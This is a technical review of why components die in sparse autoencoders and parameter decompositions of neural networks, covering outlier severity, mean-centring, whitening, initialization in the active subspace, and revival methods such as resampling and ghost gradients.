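A live subcomponent is important on 2.1% of tokens on average, but some are important almost everywhere. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the query matrix is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one subcomponent of the key matrix is important on 99.8%. Together they make the layer attend to recent tokens, which is useful at nearly every position.

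Layer 1 has unusually few live subcomponents. Its query matrix has only 15 out of 512, and its key matrix has 48 out of 512. The value and output matrices have 226 and 97, each out of 1,024. The two MLP matrices together have 462 out of 6,656.

### Is the rest spare capacity?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition had more capacity than it needed. Their best evidence comes from training decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither the reconstruction nor the number in use per token changed much. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents increased roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

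The share of dead subcomponents therefore depends mostly on how many the researchers start with. With 6,500 to 7,000 alive, that share would be about 65% in the smallest run and 96% in the largest. The experiment is also evidence against failed training as the main cause. If a fixed proportion of subcomponents got stuck at zero importance by accident, starting with four times as many should leave about four times as many alive.

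Whether the live subcomponents correspond one for one to the network's mechanisms is less clear. The experiment varied capacity, but the number of live subcomponents also depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that too strong an importance penalty makes a decomposition collapse, and that too weak a frequency penalty produces subcomponents that are fewer in number and have mixed roles. In some decompositions, they saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their response was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. In that case, the network would have more mechanisms than live subcomponents.

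Redundancy can also lower the count of live subcomponents. Suppose the network outputs "yes" if a total exceeds 1, and two interchangeable subcomponents each add 2. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. Giving one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0 therefore satisfies the requirement, with a lower penalty than giving both an importance of 1. If the same subcomponent gets 0 on every input, it counts as dead even though it could replace the other.

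The number of live subcomponents may be more stable across runs than the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that subcomponents write to and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 2.7% of the live subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest run, compared with 57% for transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. This is good evidence that the extra subcomponents did not split existing ones into narrower versions. But the 2.7% figure doesn't show how many of the other subcomponents had one match and how many had none, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the similarity between runs as low.

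The two counts also differ for the same decomposition. The run at normal capacity has 9,972 live subcomponents in the table but fewer than 7,000 in the experiment, which counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. The experiment's count should be the higher one, because importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent can only meet the table's threshold of a mean above $10^{-6}$ if its importance is above zero on more than one token in a million. Something else must differ, perhaps a minimum importance for "active" or a restriction to the MLP matrices, which are the only ones the transcoders replace.

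The threshold of $10^{-6}$ can misclassify subcomponents in both directions. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on one token in 2 million has a mean of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and counts as dead, even though the network would have needed it about 6,500 times in the roughly 13 billion tokens used to train the decomposition. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.001 on 1% of tokens has a mean of $10^{-5}$ and counts as alive, though removing it would hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the mean to a count of active tokens because subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless importances. They also report that the means usually fall into two groups with a sharp gap between them. If the threshold lies in that gap, moving it a little changes the count very little. But the gap can't reveal mechanisms that the sampled text never triggers, which is the same sampling problem as with latents.

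### What a dead subcomponent still carries

A dead subcomponent can still hold part of the weight matrix, because the subcomponents have to sum to that matrix, whereas a dead latent contributes nothing on the sample.

Whatever the subcomponents fail to cover goes into a remainder for each matrix,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

so the total is always exact. The method sets the importance of $\Delta$ to zero by definition and penalises its size. A subcomponent can therefore lower the loss by filling in part of the matrix, even if no output depends on that part.

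The incentive is strong in this model because the mismatch with the weights accounted for nearly all the loss at the end of training. The mean squared remainder was $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and its penalty had a weight of $10^7$, so it contributed 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6. In the toy network, five subcomponents already made up the whole matrix, so the others weren't needed to fill in a remainder and could shrink toward zero.

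The query matrix of layer 1 is 768 by 768, and its decomposition has 15 live subcomponents and 497 dead ones. Each subcomponent has rank one, so the live ones sum to a matrix of rank at most 15. If the query matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, the dead subcomponents and the remainder must supply at least 753 of its 768 dimensions. The remainder must supply some of these, because all 512 subcomponents together have a rank of at most 512.

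A weight matrix can contain parts that the output doesn't need. Some read directions in which the layer's inputs never point on the sampled text, and others write to directions that later layers don't use. But an unusual input could point in one of the unused input directions and activate a subcomponent that had been dead. Deleting a dead subcomponent from the weights therefore changes the network, as deleting an expert from a language model does.

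### Removing what is unneeded

If the importances were exactly right, removing unneeded subcomponents would not make the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They also expressed each loss as a percentage of the original model's training, so 10% means that the original model had reached the same loss after a tenth of its training. All rows except the first leave out the remainder $\Delta$.

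| What the model keeps | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents shrunk by random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents with zero importance are not quite useless as a group, because removing them all raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. This means the probability of the actual next token falls by about a fifth on a typical token. Random masks do less damage because they remove only half of each such subcomponent on average. Also removing the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have trained the model to do well with only the important subcomponents.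 They chose not to, because such a model could produce the right output in new ways that have little to do with how the original network works.

Masks chosen to be harmful do far more damage. To find them, an optimiser searched for the worst values of $r_c$ on a batch of 128 texts, again changing only what the importances left free. Each subcomponent's $r_c$ was the same throughout the batch, so the masks couldn't be tailored to each text. The table gives the divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

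| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random masks gave a divergence of about 0.24 in a somewhat milder test that masked only some of the matrices at a time. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, even though every subcomponent with an importance of 1 is still in place. After 20 steps, the text it generated still made some sense.

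Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents each add a little interference to an output, half of them $+0.1$ and half $-0.1$. The total is zero, and random masks typically shift it by about 0.3. An optimiser can shift it by 5 by removing all the positive ones and keeping the negative ones. Preventing this would require counting all 100 as needed, although the network uses none of them. They don't know where to draw the line, but they suggest requiring only that the output survive the removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

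By that standard, the importances are a reasonable guide to what the model can lose in random amounts and a rougher guide to what it can lose all at once, but they don't guarantee that any particular combination is safe to remove. The removal tests also mix dead subcomponents with live ones. On an average token, the subcomponents with zero importance include all or nearly all of the 28,940 dead ones, plus about 9,770 live ones that the model needs on other tokens. Some of the damage may come from the live group alone. To find out whether the dead subcomponents are dispensable, one would have to remove only those, on every token, and then use the optimiser to search for harmful combinations among them alone.

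## Components that are inactive before training begins

A latent can be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues concluded this while trying to explain why one recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. The recipe was the same, so they looked for the cause in the activations. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, so the type of network couldn't explain the difference either. In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates of the activation vector were large and nearly constant across tokens.

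### A constant shift and a varying signal

Training starts from random encoder directions and, in this analysis, from biases of zero. The pre-activation of latent $i$ is then $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its encoder direction, with length one. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector over many tokens. Writing $x$ as $\mu + (x - \mu)$ splits the score into two parts:

$$p_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

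The shift is the same on every input, and only the signal depends on the input's content. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, where the first is always 10 and the second is either $+1$ or $-1$. The average is $\mu = (10, 0)$.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Shift | Score at $+1$ | Score at $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
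| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | −6 | −5.2 | −6.8 |

Latent D never has a positive score, so it is dead under any rule that includes a ReLU. With top-k selection and $k = 1$, B and C are also dead, because A always scores higher even when their scores are positive. A fires on both inputs, so its firing does not distinguish them. Only C's score changes sign between the inputs, but the rule never selects C.

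### Outlier severity

How many latents end up like B, C and D depends on how large the shifts are compared with the signals. Simon and colleagues measure this with the outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate across tokens. In the example, $\gamma = 10/1 = 10$.

If $g$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and $v$ is a fixed vector, then $g \cdot v$ is normal with standard deviation $\|v\|$. Dividing $g$ by its length, which is close to $\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large, gives a random direction $w$, so $w \cdot v$ is approximately normal with standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts of different latents therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the signals typically have a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

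**Scores that are never positive.** Suppose a latent has a shift of $-t$. It fires only if its signal exceeds $t$ on at least one of $N$ sampled inputs. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. If signals are normal, the expected number of inputs on which the signal exceeds $t$ is

$$N\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt{d}}{\|\sigma\|}\right)\right].$$

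Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if this number is below one, which happens when

$$t > C\,\frac{\|\sigma\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of latents below it:

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions $d$ cancels out, so the formula applies equally to narrow and wide networks.

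**Scores that never reach the top $k$.** When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signals can hardly change the ranking. Nearly the same $k$ latents then win on every input, and the score needed to join them is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed:

$$t_k\,\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Repeating the argument with this score in place of zero gives

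$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With 100,000 samples, $C = 4.265$, and with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k = 2.418$. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma = 0.853$, so the two formulas give $\Phi(-0.853) = 19.7\%$ and $\Phi(1.565) = 94.1\%$. The table also includes $\gamma = 10$ and the limit of very large $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top $k$ | Positive at times, but always outranked | Alive |
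|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.1% | 74.4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 97.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% | 49.2% | 0.8% |

The figure for the top $k$ includes the latents that are never positive, because a latent that cannot exceed zero cannot exceed a higher score. The total at $\gamma = 5$ is therefore 94.1%, and adding the 19.7% that are never positive would count them twice. Simon and colleagues sometimes include the never-positive latents in "dead-by-TopK" and sometimes exclude them. For the genomic model Evo1, one of their plots shows 17% of latents as never positive and 79% as dead-by-TopK, while a table gives 95.9% as dead-by-TopK.

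The latents that remain active are far from sparse. At $\gamma = 5$, the 64 active latents on each token come from a pool of only about 480, so each latent in the pool fires on 13% of tokens on average, instead of the usual 0.78%. At $\gamma = 10$, the pool shrinks to about 190 latents, and the average rises to 34%.

Testing more samples would show few of these latents to be active. With a million samples instead of 100,000, $C$ rises only to 4.75, and the shares at $\gamma = 5$ fall to about 17% and 93%. A latent that detects a rare concept will fire if the sample is large enough, but these latents would fire only if the signal were many times its usual size, which practically never happens under a normal distribution.

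### Where the approximation fails

The top-k formula gives too low an estimate when $\gamma$ is small because it leaves the signals out of the score a component needs to reach the top k. On a single input, the scores are projections of $x$, whose length is about $\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2}$. This raises the required score by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$. The correction changes the estimate only from 94.1% to 94.7% at $\gamma = 5$, but from 3% to 20% at $\gamma = 1$. In tests on artificial data, Simon and colleagues found a close match only above $\gamma = 3$.

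Both formulas also assume that signals follow a normal distribution, but some layers have heavier tails. The largest of 100,000 normal signals is typically about 4.3 standard deviations. In layer 29 of ESM3, the median of this maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. With such extreme inputs, some latents that the formula counts as dead rise above zero. Using 8.0 in place of $C$ at $\gamma = 10$ lowers the predicted never-positive share from 33.5% to 21%. Measured shares in ESM3 and a related model, ESM2-650M, were 5 to 15% below the prediction in the layers where the problem was most visible. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, identifies such layers from the activations alone.

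### Artificial data and 454 real layers

Simon and colleagues tested the cause directly on artificial activations with a known structure. Each vector had 50 coordinates and was the sum of 5 directions drawn from a set of 100, plus a constant in the first coordinate. Raising the constant raised $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50, and the share of dead latents rose with it every time. They then kept the mean fixed and changed the spread of the data. The death rates followed the same curves, so they depend on the ratio of the mean to the spread, not on the size of the mean alone.

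They then counted dead latents in untrained autoencoders on 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$. The layers aren't independent tests, since 47 of them come from ESM3 alone. But the relationship also held within model families, so differences between language and biology can't fully explain it.

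A rank correlation shows only that layers with higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead latents, and doesn't test the predicted percentages. For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15 and the top-k formula gives 98.4% dead latents, very close to the 98% that Simon and colleagues measured at initialization. For layer 24 of ESM3, where they ran most of their tests on that model, $\gamma$ is about 8 and the formula gives 97%, but they report 83% for ESM3. Layer 24 is one of the layers with heavy tails, which probably explains part of the difference.

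The GPT-2 result also fits, since $\gamma$ is below 1 in the layer shown. However, latents that are dead at initialization can become active during training as the weights and biases change. In GPT-2's worst layer, a third of the latents were dead before training, and in AlphaFold3 the share of dead latents fell from 98% before training to 72%.

The correlations also depend on how $\gamma$ is measured. Multiplying a token's activation vector by a positive number does not change the ranking or signs of the scores, so differences in length between tokens cannot affect which latents are selected, but they do increase $\|\sigma\|$ and lower $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token's vector before computing $\gamma$, though they train the autoencoders on the original vectors. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, skipping this step reversed the relationship, giving a correlation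 of $-0.61$ between $\gamma$ and death across layers.

Because the derivation requires only random linear scores followed by top-k selection, it should also apply to a router whose biases start at zero. With 64 experts, one chosen per token and $\gamma = 5$, the formula predicts that about 90% of the experts would receive no tokens at the start. Simon and colleagues did not test routers, and a load-balancing loss might correct the imbalance quickly. But when the activations have a large mean, the random advantage that can start routing collapse might be large rather than slight.

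### Subtracting the mean

If the shift kills these latents, removing it should keep them alive. The encoder already subtracts a bias $b$ from its input, so a researcher can start $b$ at $\mu$ instead of zero:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Mean-centring removes the shift while leaving the encoder directions and the data unchanged. With this change, Simon and colleagues found that the share of latents that were dead before training fell from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. Neither comparison used an auxiliary loss. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because only the offset changed.

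In four of the 19 models, the ordinary average was the wrong point to subtract. A few tokens with extremely long vectors pull the average away from where most tokens lie, so subtracting it can give ordinary tokens a new offset. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, is much less sensitive to such tokens. The table shows the share of latents dead at initialization, using the layer of each model where the choice between average and median mattered most.

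| Model and layer | No centring | Average subtracted | Geometric median subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, subtracting the average was worse than not subtracting it. These results also support the explanation, because a badly chosen centre creates the kind of offset that should kill latents.

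The latents that centring keeps active also seem to be useful. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with $k = 16$ on layer 24 of ESM3 and looked for latents that detect biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Latents | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
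|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the uncentred dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 latents added 12 concepts, while centring the 2,048-latent dictionary added 39. The test covered 187 concepts, which Simon and colleagues had selected from 833 because earlier work on a related model had detected them at least moderately well. Some of the gain may be unrelated to dead latents, because without centring, some of the live latents have to reproduce the mean on every token, which leaves fewer to represent anything else.

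On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, where the true directions are known, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

Centring also helped autoencoders that don't use top-k selection. With JumpReLU, it cut the share of dead latents after training on the vision model DINOv2-L from 62.8% to zero. The share also reached zero on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but more than 640 latents were active per input on those models, against a target of 64. Avoiding dead latents is much easier when ten times as many are active per input, so these two results are weak evidence of centring's effect.

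### Activations that vary in only a few directions

In their plain-language conference summary, Simon and colleagues write that subtracting the average activation eliminated dead latents in every model they tested. Their paper reports an exception for Evo1, where subtracting the average reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training.

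Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 4 directions account for 99% of their variance. These directions are principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. After centring, the variance of a latent's score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i) = w_i^{\top} \Sigma\, w_i ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the variance is spread over many components, random encoder directions all receive about the same amount. If a few components have nearly all of it, the latents that happen to point along them have much larger scores and take most of the places.

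The four latents from the earlier example show the same effect. Subtracting $(10, 0)$ leaves $(0, +1)$ or $(0, -1)$, so the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 0.8 on the first input and the negatives of these on the second. All four latents now have positive scores on the first input, but with $k = 1$ only C fires there. No latent fires on the second input, so A, B and D are still dead.

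In Evo1, the median score variance was 2.9 times as high for live latents as for dead ones. But variance alone doesn't determine which latents die. A latent never overtakes a stronger one if their scores rise and fall together, while a weaker latent may survive if its score peaks on inputs where the strong ones have low scores.

To measure how concentrated the variance is, Simon and colleagues use the effective rank. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance along component $j$, and $q_j = \lambda_j / \sum_m \lambda_m$ its share of the total. Then

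$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big).$$

Four components with equal variances have an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2. In Evo1, the effective rank is about 3, or 0.07% of the number of dimensions.

### Whitening

Whitening equalises the variances before the autoencoder receives the activations. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, describe the calculation:

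1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from a sample of activations and compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Factor it as $\Sigma = EDE^{\top}$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains their variances.
3. Replace each activation vector with $\tilde{x} = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x - \mu)$.

The last step rotates the vector so that each coordinate corresponds to one component, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. A direction with a variance of 100 shrinks by a factor of 10. In practice, the method adds a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by values near zero. Multiplying by $ED^{1/2}$ and adding $\mu$ reverses the transformation.

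On Evo1, whitening reduced death at initialization from 73% to zero. To confirm that unequal variances were responsible, Simon and colleagues gradually equalized them by replacing each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$. Death fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$. The variances need not be fully equal, since at that point two directions whose variances originally differed by a factor of 1,000 still differ by a factor of 16. Rescaling each original coordinate to the same variance reduced death only to 49%, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

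Whitening can change what the autoencoder learns. If training measures the reconstruction error on the whitened vectors, an error in a direction that hardly varies counts as much as one in a direction with 1,000 times the variance. Some of the revived latents may then describe noise. Sarawatula and Klindt avoid this change to the loss by converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. They still found slightly worse reconstruction in tests on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With top-k autoencoders, the share of variance explained fell from 0.837 to 0.794, while the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809. Two measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts did not change significantly.

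Those gains may have little to do with dead latents, which Sarawatula and Klindt did not count. Their whitening also includes mean-centring, and they did not test the two steps separately.

### Starting in the directions that vary

A less extreme concentration occurs in the outputs of attention blocks, which move information between tokens in a language model. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared these outputs with the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its result. They trained autoencoders on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, with 64 active per token.

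| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

The two kinds of activation differ greatly, but effective rank doesn't predict all the differences. Layer 23's attention output has a higher effective rank than layer 15's, but also slightly more dead latents. Wang and colleagues don't settle the causal mechanism. They also started their biases at zero and don't report $\gamma$, so a mean offset may have caused some of the dead latents.

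Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights rather than the activations. It projects each latent's random direction onto the leading principal components (768 by default), so every latent starts in the subspace where the data vary most. With 50 active latents per token on layer 15, the number of dead latents after training fell from about 16,100 to 4, and reconstruction improved. Projecting onto randomly chosen directions worsened the results, so the benefit comes from using the directions along which the data vary most, not just from using fewer directions.

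This method does not solve the problem in Evo1. Even among the leading 768 components, one or two account for nearly all the variance, so the competition stays as unequal as before. Simon and colleagues got low death rates only by keeping just one or two components. All 8,192 latents then start on a single line or in a single plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Checks to run before training

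A single batch of activations is enough to calculate $\gamma$ and effective rank, once each token's vector has been normalised. Simon and colleagues recommend starting the bias at the geometric median for most models, since this adds no computation when the autoencoder is in use. They give no value of $\gamma$ above which centring becomes necessary. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the corrected top-k formula predicts that about 20% of latents will be dead at $\gamma = 1$ and 72% at $\gamma = 2$, so even a modest offset is worth removing.

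They suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. They base this on one layer from each of the 19 models, the one where centring left the most dead latents. Eight of these layers were below 2%. After centring, five of the eight still had 21% to 73% dead latents, while the other three had at most 2.3%. None of the 11 layers above 2% had more than 1% dead. In this sample, the threshold therefore identified every layer with many dead latents, but also three that didn't need whitening.

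The 2% threshold doesn't apply to the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues report, because they calculate the shares $q_j$ from standard deviations instead of variances. This makes the shares more equal and the rank higher. In the example with 97% of the variance in one component, their method gives an effective rank of 2.2 instead of 1.2.

A more direct check is to measure death at initialization as Simon and colleagues do, by encoding 100,000 activation vectors with an untrained autoencoder and counting the latents that the rule never selects. If many are dead, repeating the count with the geometric median subtracted shows how many of them are dead because of the offset. Other latents always outrank any that are still dead, and in that case a low effective rank suggests whitening as the remedy.

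## Components that die during training, and methods that revive them

Training revives some of the latents that are dead at initialization and kills others that were alive. Once a latent stops firing it usually stays dead, because training adjusts its weights only through inputs on which it fires. Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. For a selected latent, the gradients of the squared error are

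$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)(x - b).$$

If the rule doesn't select the latent, $z_i = 0$ and the first gradient is zero. The second is also zero, because a small change in $w_i$ would leave $z_i$ at zero. A dead latent therefore can't move towards a useful direction, even a nearby one. Before it can move, either the scores of other latents must fall until it outranks them, or the shared bias $b$ must change in a way that raises its score.

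### How live latents die

A strong sparsity penalty can kill a latent before it has learned anything. Suppose the latent's decoder direction has length one and the other latents leave an error of size $c$ along it. With activation $z$, the loss along this direction is

$$(c - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which is lowest at $z = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent facing an error of 2 settles at 1.5. If the error along its direction never exceeds 0.4, the penalty pushes its activation to zero on every input. Early in training many latents are in that position, because they don't yet point in a useful direction. Anthropic's researchers, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, call this a constant struggle. Their training recipe, also on the Transformer Circuits Thread, starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training, or 10,000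 steps of a typical 200,000.

Simon and colleagues confirmed that the penalty can kill latents by itself. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using mean-centring so that no latent was dead at the start. With the largest penalty they tried, about 80% of latents were dead by the end of training.

Simon and colleagues warn that lowering $k$ during training can kill latents, just as a strong penalty does. If $k$ drops from 64 to 16, for example, any latent whose best rank across all tokens is between 17 and 64 stops activating and so receives no gradient.

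With a high learning rate, one large update can leave a latent's scores negative on every input. The evidence for this is thinner. Gao and colleagues mention only anecdotally that lower learning rates reduced the number of dead latents. Simon and colleagues write that on artificial data, changing the learning rate alone raised the dead share from near zero to over 90%, with or without centring. But in the caption to their plot of that experiment, they report under 6% dead with centring at every learning rate.

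The optimiser can also cause latents to die. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages shrink towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the first new gradient $g$ enters the averages as $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate, compared with 1 for a latent whose gradient is steady. Because the first average takes many steps to decay, a single activation moves the weights by about 32 times the learning rate in total. Simon and colleagues note that such an update can immediately make the latent inactive again. Wang and colleagues reduced this kind of death with SparseAdam, which updates the averages only for latents with a non-zero gradient.

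### Recovery without a remedy

Simon and colleagues studied recovery mainly on artificial activations, where they could set the outlier severity $\gamma$, the size of the mean relative to the variation around it. Their standard autoencoder for this data had 100 latents and $k = 5$, and they trained for up to 2 million steps of 4,096 vectors each. They tracked two groups of dead latents, never-positive latents and outranked latents, whose scores are sometimes positive but never reach the top $k$.

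At $\gamma = 20$, the outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps. Early in training, the live latents that point towards the mean learn to reproduce it, which requires large activations because their decoder directions have a fixed length. Once they reproduce it fully, their activations shrink, the score needed to reach the top $k$ drops sharply, and outranked latents begin to enter it. Freezing the bias $b$ hardly changed the revival, so the revival doesn't depend on the bias learning the mean.

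The never-positive latents depend on the bias to revive. None revived when the bias was frozen, and when it was trained normally, their number fell slowly and had not reached zero after 2 million steps. The bias learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had learned about 90% at $\gamma = 20$ and only 50–70% at $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead at the end.

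One reason the bias learns slowly is that encoder weights multiply the input and the bias doesn't. Suppose each step can change a parameter by 0.001, and the mean is 200 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. Changing a latent's weight on that coordinate by 0.001 moves the latent's score by 0.2. The bias has to go from 0 to 200, which takes 200,000 steps even if every step is in the right direction. Simon and colleagues tested this with an optimiser that changes every parameter by the same amount. The latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. The bias had learned about 60% of the mean after a million steps when the mean had length 10, and barely moved when the length was 200 or more.

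The bias also learns the mean slowly because latents that already reproduce the mean remove the error that would otherwise move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training at the same $\gamma$, it had learned 87% after a million steps.

Recovery time therefore depends on the length of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have $\gamma \approx 15$, and about 98% of latents start dead in both. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. (The 72% that Simon and colleagues report elsewhere for AlphaFold3 presumably comes from a different run.) On three real models, including AlphaFold3, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000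 steps.

### Resampling

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, doesn't rely on gradients to reach the dead latents. It interrupts training from time to time and replaces their weights:

1. List the latents that have not fired for a set number of inputs.
2. Find directions in which the reconstruction error is high.
3. Reset the weights of the dead latents so that they point towards those directions.
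4. Resume training.

Resampling assumes that a large error marks a concept the dictionary lacks, but the error could also be noise or a mixture of concepts. Replacing weights takes little compute, but researchers have to choose how often to do it and when a latent counts as dead. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) object to these extra settings and to treating latents only after they have died. Resampling also works less well as dictionaries grow. According to the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

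### Ghost gradients

In the same issue, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, an extra loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every step. Here, a latent counts as dead after 2 million tokens without activating.

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the error $e$.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential: $g = \sum_{i\,\text{dead}} \exp(p_i)\, d_i$.
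3. Scale $g$ by a factor $c$ that makes it half as long as $e$.
4. Compute $\|e - c\,g\|^2$ and rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss.
5. Add the result to the total loss, treating both scaling factors as constants when computing gradients.

The exponential and its slope are positive even when the score is far below zero, so every dead latent receives a gradient. Scaling $g$ to half the length of the error is meant to make the dead latents' output too small, so that training raises their scores. This works only if the output points roughly in the direction of the error. With one dead latent, the gradient raises the score only if the angle between its decoder direction and the error is under 60 degrees. At larger angles, the gradient at first lowers the score while turning the decoder direction towards the error.

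Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling at the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubles the computation, but a smaller autoencoder trained with it could still need less computation than a larger one with half its latents dead.

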